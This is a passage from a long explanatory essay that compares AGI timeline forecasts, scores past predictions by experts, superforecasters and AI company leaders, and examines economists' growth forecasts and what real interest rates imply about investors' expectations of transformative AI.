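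Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also worries that some people are overreacting and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks many of them were just catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months.

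These updates are not independent. Davidson, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project were all responding to the same METR assessment, and they read each other's work. One of the methods behind the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is Davidson's own simple model. If METR's assessment had a 20% chance of being badly wrong, five forecasters who relied on it would have a 20% chance of all being wrong together. If they relied instead on five independent sources, each with the same chance of error, the chance of all five being wrong would be about 1 in 3,000.

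Copying someone else's forecast can be reasonable, since people who know less should often defer to people who know more. But a run of similar forecasts that were copied deserves much less weight than the same number of independent ones. Sceptics can copy each other too, and a researcher who has never thought hard about AGI may give whatever date sounds respectable to colleagues.

### Do motives explain the forecasts?

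People who expect AGI soon have a stronger reason to work at an AI company than people who think current methods are a dead end. The skeptics are more likely to stay in a university and work on something else. This sorting would make company staff predict earlier dates than academics even if everyone were honest and nobody's employer influenced them.

Company heads also need to raise money. A commenter on Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* wrote that they are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines, and compared them with tobacco executives discussing the safety of tobacco. This motive is a good reason not to take their word for it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2029. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that a company head would predict it if it were coming, and an 80% chance if it weren't. Hearing the prediction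 should then raise your estimate only slightly, to about 33%, and the motive gives you no reason to go below 30%.

The record so far also counts against dismissing them. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, while most other groups had expected too little progress. People also don't always forecast in line with their interests. When Erdil gave the 2045 date, he was a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aimed to automate all work, and an earlier date would presumably have helped to promote the company. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, yet he wants AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they have better security and better ways to control AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

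Academics and campaigners also have motives that could bias their forecasts. A professor who predicts AGI by 2028 risks looking foolish in two years, whereas a prediction of 2050 probably can't be checked until after they retire. Researchers who have spent their careers on alternatives to current methods may also be reluctant to believe that current methods are enough. The AI Futures Project is known for a scenario set in 2027 and is campaigning for a slowdown, so its forecasters have reasons to find evidence for 2027 persuasive. Still, in 2025 they moved their forecast dates several years later, which suggests that they don't only want to cause alarm.

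Access to unreleased models and internal data may give company staff a better reason for predicting early dates. METR saw some of this material at Anthropic, but much of the detail remains secret. Private information can't explain the whole disagreement, though, because Erdil works inside a leading AI company and expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who doesn't work at one.

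## Whose forecasts have held up so far?

Most forecasts from the past few years underestimated how fast AI would improve. The main exceptions came from the heads of AI companies, who predicted several things for 2025 that hadn't happened by the end of the year. Few of the forecasts whose outcomes are known looked more than about three years ahead, so they are limited evidence about who is right on AGI.

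### Forecasts with known outcomes

In October 2026, Todd compared a range of forecasts with outcomes. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, whose first results Murphy and colleagues had published a year earlier. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI, ran a separate survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores their answers. The table gives each group's median. Annualised revenue is the current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year.

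| Group | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| AI Digest respondents | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, at the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| AI Digest respondents | 62% on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
| AI Digest respondents | $16 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
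| LEAP experts | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Over three years too slow |
| LEAP public | 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Over three years too slow |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | At least five months too slow |
| LEAP experts | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | Probably too low |
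| AI researchers | A famous open mathematics problem solved by AI in about 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years too slow |

Todd's figures mostly agree with the original data, but he slightly overstates how much people underestimated AI's time horizons. He writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's medians ranged from 3.0 hours for the public to 3.5 for superforecasters, and METR didn't publish its 3.1-hour figure until 8 May. At that point AI had passed only the public's forecast. Todd's own forecast was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track. If he is right, all three groups' forecasts were far too low.

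Some of the other misses came partly from bad starting figures. According to Todd, most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had told its panellists that the figure in late 2024 was 2%, which Murphy and colleagues later revised to 4.1%. The panellists' forecast was therefore too low even though they expected AI's share of work to double and it grew by only about 40%.

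The AI Digest survey had a similar problem with revenue. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4x, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

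Scoring long-range forecasts early also makes forecasters look more cautious than they were. A forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. The LEAP experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and if that proves much too optimistic, it won't count against them until then.

The AI Digest survey avoids this bias because all its questions ended on the same date. Its respondents were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. That is a much better record than LEAP's, but these respondents were far more bullish than most AI researchers, with half expecting HLMI by 2030. They still predicted only about half the actual revenue.

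### Have AI experts done better than superforecasters?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the chance each group had given to what happened.

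| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, and Todd finds the same ranking in more recent forecasts. But the experts in the tournament may have done better partly because they expected rapid progress in technology generally. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

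*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, cites earlier comparisons in which both forecasters and experts underestimated how fast AI would progress, and experts underestimated it more. So there isn't a strong case for always trusting one group over the other.

Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat the rule. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Still, the result gives some support to the trend-based methods behind the shortest AGI timelines.

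Deciding which trend to extend is difficult. In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that low benchmark scores tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed number of points. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

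### The mathematics forecasts

The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. Twenty-one months after the survey, OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof shows that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, sometimes "blow up", or become infinite.

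People who answered later did somewhat better. In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help solve one. The experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off".

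Few people said publicly that it would happen soon. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with predicting it in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, from the summer of 2026, still described the remaining Millennium problems as out of AI's reach. It also quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who thought more computing power could change that.

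The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, so it could stay open long after an AI finds it.

Todd had expected a bigger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. In mathematics, that gap turned out to be small. This is good evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what it has seen, but weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because proofs are unusually easy to check.

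Sceptics are often hard to score because they don't attach dates to their doubts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed it was time to panic if AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that people who set such tests now choose a harder one after each success. Changing the test can be reasonable if the old one measured the wrong thing, but someone who changes it after every success is no longer making a forecast.

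### How has *AI 2027* done?

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's many numerical predictions with what had happened. They calculated how fast each measure was moving as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65%. Lifland and colleagues raised that estimate to 70–90% in August.

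The scenario came out in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff runs from about 21 to 32 months after that. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or December 2027 to May 2029. At 80%, the middle of the August range, it would run from mid-2027 to August 2028. These dates are based on a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

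The overall figure hides large differences between measures:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

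The grade also depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66% in February, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. For time horizons, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's original model, but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, because the graph contained an error. A critic could fairly use the lower figure, since the graph is what readers saw.

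In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. So although the scenario may have overestimated the pace of progress on most measures, it may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research, the measure that matters most to its story.

Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. He also points out that it showed the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected events to move at somewhat less than 100% of the scenario's pace.

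### Company leaders and older predictions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five and judged four of them wrong. Three of those four came from company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

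The site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions, so one hit in five isn't a fair estimate of how often such predictions come true. The results also depend on the scoring rule, as the fourth miss shows. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The site counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That rise shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well AI could read a scan in 2021.

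Todd offers a rough correction for company leaders' predictions: things they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. In late 2025, these leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, one to four years away. Nobody has tested the correction on predictions that long, but if it holds, the range becomes one to twelve years, or 2026 to 2037.

People have also been predicting human-level AI too early for decades. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes Platt's Law, an old observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. That is soon enough to interest people, but the forecaster will probably have retired by then. The researchers who in 2024 gave 2054 for a famous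 mathematics problem also chose a date 30 years away, but theirs was far too late. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that experts polled in 2012 and 2013 expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than 30 years. Nobody can score that forecast yet.

### Who was right about the economy?

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and as of October 2026 they were right. Todd, for example, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Some jobs may be exceptions. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that AI was reducing entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to it, though they describe its overall effect on employment as small.

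The AI Digest respondents expected more public alarm than there was. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. They also expected too little revenue, so they weren't simply too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI's effects.

A correct forecast of a normal economy in 2026 doesn't help much in choosing between AGI timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have made it.

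### What does a short-range record prove about the next ten years?

AI Impacts' 2016 survey shows how misleading an early score can be. In 2023, Alexander checked its predictions for 32 milestones, and the researchers looked like excellent forecasters, because six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six later, mostly by small margins. When a new group answered the same questions in 2022, however, nine milestones came earlier than expected and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of those nine three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

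Alexander's explanation is that both groups based their forecasts on how hard a task sounded, and always put moderately hard-sounding tasks five to ten years away. That estimate happened to be about right in 2016 but was badly wrong by 2022. If he is right, the first group's good record came partly from luck and was a poor guide to how well the same method would work later.

The 2016 group's longer-range forecasts have also been inaccurate. The researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 and to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. AI has now proved such theorems, 40 years early, while Erdil was still predicting laundry folding at roughly human speed for 2027. The researchers had the order backwards, which someone who checked only their average error could have missed.

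Another problem is that the errors are related. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But a single cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress in language models, could easily produce them all, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake about AI rather than four separate ones. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities.

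People who disagree about AGI often do about equally well on short-range questions. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. It says Lifland and Erdil disagree in roughly this way. In the 2022 tournament, there was also almost no relationship between people's short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

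The choice of questions affects the ranking too. Benchmarks and revenue make up most of Todd's comparison because they are easy to score, but they are also where AI has done best. A comparison based on robots, new medicines or office work with unclear instructions might have favoured people who expected slower progress. AI companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes a high score weaker evidence of general ability.

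Many of the scorers were forecasters themselves. Todd is a member of LEAP, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and the AI Futures Project helped write Epoch AI's review. Todd does report his own worst misses, and the first grade Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their scenario was unflattering. But even honest scorers have to choose which predictions to include and how to combine them, and people tend to find good reasons for choices that suit them.

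The 2022 tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the two groups' forecasts will differ little in accuracy, because both considered that outcome by far the most likely.

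## How quickly do forecasters think AGI would change the economy?

Most economists think even very capable AI would change the economy gradually. Economists who were asked to suppose that AI will outperform people at most tasks by 2030 gave a median forecast of 3.5% annual US growth in the late 2040s, compared with about 2.4% recently. A minority of forecasters think growth could reach 30% a year.

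An AI that can do an accountant's work earns nothing from accountancy until firms buy it, connect it to their records and trust the results. Investors care about when this happens because that is when the profits arrive. If customers take ten years longer than expected to adopt an AI, discounting at 5% a year cuts the present value of those profits by almost two-fifths, even if the AI arrives on time. Similarly, interest rates depend on how fast investors expect the economy to grow, not directly on what AI can do.

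### Growth forecasts from five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI company employees, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts", so they don't show whether people who build AI expect faster growth than people who study it.

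Respondents forecast economic growth based on everything they believed, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The rapid scenario is roughly AGI plus very good robots. By the end of 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The researchers reminded respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work might delay its use.

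The table shows each group's average probability for the rapid scenario and its median forecasts of annual growth in US GDP, the value of everything the country produces.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth 2025–2029 | Same, if rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | Same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
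| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The last column is the most useful for AGI because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, and the 2025–2029 forecasts cover years before that AI exists. By the late 2040s, firms would have had at least fourteen years to use it, but the median economist still expects growth slightly below the US average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

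In the rapid scenario, a quarter of AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, far above the medians, whereas three-quarters of economists forecast 4.5% or less. Individual economists were also very unsure, with a median 10th percentile of 1% and a median 90th percentile of 7%.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 on the economists' rapid forecast than on their overall forecast, because small differences in growth add up. Shareholders might gain more than that, because economists also expect workers' share of output to be 45% in the rapid scenario and 50% overall. Income that doesn't go to workers would then be about 38% larger. Not all of that income is profit, but an investor who looked only at GDP would miss part of the effect. Economists also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050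 in the rapid scenario, with AI responsible for about 10 million of the lost jobs.

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* recommends the survey to investors as a more grounded guide than predictions of 30% growth or mass unemployment. It is probably the best survey on the subject, but only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed it. The Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the respondents "leading economists", though only two of the 69 came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn people's forecasts towards them.

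### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

Economists can forecast different growth because they expect different AI progress or because they expect the same progress to have different effects. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 to separate these two sources of disagreement. About 84% of the variation came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for only 0.3%. For 2045–2049, these two kinds of disagreement accounted for 19.4% and 0.3%.

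The researchers conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that the main dispute was about how fast AI would improve.

But the result depends on most respondents expecting AI progress to have little effect on growth. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance and another gives it 45%. If both think it would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 points. If both think it would add 27 points, their forecasts differ by almost 11. Similarly, in Karger and colleagues' own worked example, two imaginary forecasters expect rapid progress to add roughly four to six points, and their disagreement about AI progress contributes more than three times as much variation as their disagreement about its effects. So the 0.3% applies to a group that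 mostly expects modest effects, and it can't explain why that group differs from people who expect 30% growth.

Respondents may also have pictured different AIs when they read the same scenario. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one person might imagine AI that barely meets the description and another might imagine superintelligence. Any resulting difference in their forecasts would look like disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because respondents' written explanations suggest that they understood the scenarios in similar ways.

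News that makes rapid AI progress more likely should therefore barely change these growth forecasts. If economists raised the chance of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50% and kept their growth forecast for each scenario, average growth in the late 2040s would rise from about 2.6% to 3.0%. Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. When LEAP asked similar questions in February 2026, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but forecast only slightly faster growth.

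### Why the slowest 10% of a job matters so much

Economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, the population is ageing, and trade wars may get worse. One economist wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first", which takes years. Others thought that work still done by people would slow everything that depends on it.

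This last argument applies when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Suppose an accountant works 40 hours a week, 36 of them on preparing accounts and four on checking stock in warehouses. An AI then makes the 36 hours of work instant. The accountant can spend all 40 hours in warehouses and serve ten times as many clients, but no more than ten times, however good the AI becomes at preparing accounts. The general rule is:

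speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not automated + share automated ÷ AI's speed relative to a person)

If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster than a person, the whole job goes only 5.3 times faster. If AI does that work a hundred times faster, the job goes 9.2 times faster, and the limit is tenfold however fast the AI gets. Automating more tasks eventually helps much more than speeding up tasks that AI already does. The limit rises to a hundredfold if AI takes over 99% of the work, and disappears if it takes over everything.

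The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold back the rest, which Jones calls "weak links". For example, Jones points out that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. Even so, Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will end about 150 years of steady growth at roughly 2%.

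Weak links also limit growth across a whole economy through prices. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains that cheap televisions and food are poor substitutes for healthcare and education, so services that are hard to make more efficient take up a growing share of people's income. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Suppose half of all spending goes on things AI can make, whose output grows by 20% a year, and half on things it can't, whose output grows by 1%. Total growth is 10.5%. If the AI-made goods become so cheap that people spend only a tenth of their money on them, total growth falls to 2.9%, even though AI is improving as fast as before.

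In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at a given task in the United States had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine that starts level with a person is twice as productive as the person after about 24 years, so the gains from automating a task build slowly. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past growth.

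Jones's forecasts vary widely with the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes the projection that AI would make output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. But in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly from a belief that automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes.

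Weak links alone can't easily explain the economists' 3.5%. A tenfold increase in output over twenty years would mean growth of 12% a year, whereas growth of 3.5% a year would only double output. The economists must also expect firms to adopt AI slowly or to automate much less than 90% of work. Their other answers suggest that they expect slow adoption. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

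### The case for explosive growth

The argument for much faster growth is that AI workers, unlike human ones, can be bought. Today, a country that builds more machines eventually runs short of people to use them, so each extra machine adds less. If AI and robots can do all the work, the economy can spend its output on more chips and robots, which adds workers as well as machines.

Suppose an economy runs entirely on machines worth $100 billion, which produce $40 billion of goods a year. It spends $10 billion replacing worn-out machines and half of the remaining $30 billion on new ones. The stock of machines and output both grow by 15% a year, doubling every five years. Then suppose AI discovers a way to double what each machine produces. Output rises to $80 billion, the economy can spend $35 billion on new machines, and growth rises to 35%. If AI keeps making such discoveries, growth keeps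 accelerating until something else runs short, such as energy, land or raw materials.

Karger and colleagues cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They also cite a model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

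Complementary tasks don't necessarily prevent explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which AI gradually takes over all tasks, even when they are complements, because machines keep improving at the tasks next in line for automation. In the model from *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. These models show that explosive growth is consistent with standard economics, but not that it is likely.

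The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will do nearly all tasks or all of them. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, which leaves room for weak links. Some may remain because customers want a human nurse or teacher, however good the robot is. People who expect explosive growth tend to think AI will soon remove most of the other weak links, including those that slow scientific research.

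### Can organisations change as fast as AI?

Even if AI could do every task, firms and governments would still have to allow its use. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

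They use medicine as an example. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. Instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight, a speed-up of only 1.5x. AI could also find ten times as many promising drugs, and hospitals with enough patients and staff could test more of them at once, but the first would still take eight years to reach the public.

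Kapoor and colleagues think such delays could be shortened. They criticise people who cite clinical trials as an obstacle without looking further, and they want researchers to ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators could work faster. They are equally critical of the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. Their position is hard to turn into a growth forecast because the delay depends partly on reforms that nobody has made yet.

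One reply is that past technologies took decades to adopt partly because people had to do all the work of adopting them, and AI may speed up its own adoption by doing some of that work. Factories had to rearrange their machinery to benefit from electricity, but an AI that can do a remote worker's job could use the same email and software as that worker. It could also write the code that connects it to a firm's old systems, train the staff and prepare documents for regulators. If established accountancy firms were still too slow to adopt AI, a new firm with a few people and thousands of AI accountants could take their clients.

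This seems right about much office work, where new firms can start quickly and customers can switch. It is less convincing where progress depends on someone else's permission or on the passage of time. An AI can prepare an application for a new drug in a minute, but a regulator still has to approve it, and a trial that checks whether patients are still healthy after five years has to run for five years.

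## What would interest rates look like if investors expected AGI soon?

If most investors expected AGI to bring explosive growth within a few years, real interest rates would probably be 10% or more. In early December 2026, the US government could borrow for ten years at just under 3% above inflation. That is far higher than a few years ago, but about what a standard formula gives for a world without AGI. Few investors with much money can therefore be expecting explosive growth soon. Bond prices are much weaker evidence about whether investors expect milder or later effects, because those expectations would barely change prices.

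### Why people who expect to be rich save less

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that bond markets did not expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information.)

They argue that someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2036 has little reason to save for then, and might rather borrow. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce, and the real interest rate has to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Someone who expects everyone to be dead by 2036 also has little reason to save. Real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

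Economists write the basic relationship as:

r = ρ + γg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much less people value something because it comes a year later.
- g is the yearly growth they expect in what they can afford to consume.
- γ (gamma) measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who is 10% richer values an extra dollar about 10% less.

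Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%. A dollar next year is worth 1% less to people because they are impatient and 2% less because they will be richer, so they lend only if they earn at least 3%. If they expected growth of 30%, they would need 31%.

AI adds two more terms:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here δ (delta) is the yearly chance of an event after which money is useless, such as human extinction. A 1% yearly chance adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. The last term accounts for uncertainty about growth, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of growth. This term lowers the interest rate because people who are unsure how rich they will be save more in case things go badly.

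The uncertainty term is tiny for the economy's ordinary ups and downs. It matters much more when people don't know what the growth rate will be for decades, because the error builds up every year, making the term h times as large for a bond lasting h years. Suppose investors used to be sure of 2% growth and now expect 4%, give or take three points, for the next 30 years. Faster growth adds two points to the 30-year yield, but uncertainty subtracts 1.35 points, so the yield rises from 3% to only 3.65%.

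### How visible would a 20% chance be?

The following example keeps ρ at 1% and γ at 1, ignores extinction, and assumes everyone knows that growth will be 2% for ten years and 10% after that. A ten-year bond matures before the jump, so its yield stays at 3%. A 30-year bond earns 3% a year for ten years and 11% a year for the next twenty, which averages 8.3%. Expectations of AGI in the late 2030s would therefore show up in the yields of long bonds.

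Suppose the jump has only a 20% chance of happening. Investors pay a price for the bond, so its yield should be calculated from the average of its prices in the two cases. With continuous compounding, $100 due in 30 years is worth $41 today if growth stays at 2% (a 3% yield) and $8 if it jumps (an 8.3% yield). Weighting those prices at 80% and 20% gives $34, which is a yield of 3.6%. Averaging the two yields directly would give about 4.1%, which is too high.

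| Chance of the jump | Price today of $100 in 30 years | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $34 | 3.6% |
| 50% | $24 | 4.7% |
| 80% | $15 | 6.4% |
| 100% | $8 | 8.3% |

Even a much bigger boom wouldn't make the 20% chance easier to detect in bond yields. If the jump would make the bond worthless, its price today would still be 80% of its ordinary value, and the yield would be 3.7%. Ordinary economic news can easily move yields by as much as that increase.

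Yields on long bonds don't always rise the most, though. If investors see a 20% chance of a jump after two years instead of ten, the ten-year yield rises to 4.0% and the 30-year yield to 3.7%. The extra yield from a moderate chance of a boom is spread over the bond's life, so a shorter bond gets more of it per year, as long as the boom comes well before the bond matures.

Chow and colleagues did a fuller calculation, in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. They found that the 30-year real rate would rise by the following amounts over a world with no chance of transformative AI:

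| Chance of transformative AI, as seen from early 2023 | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

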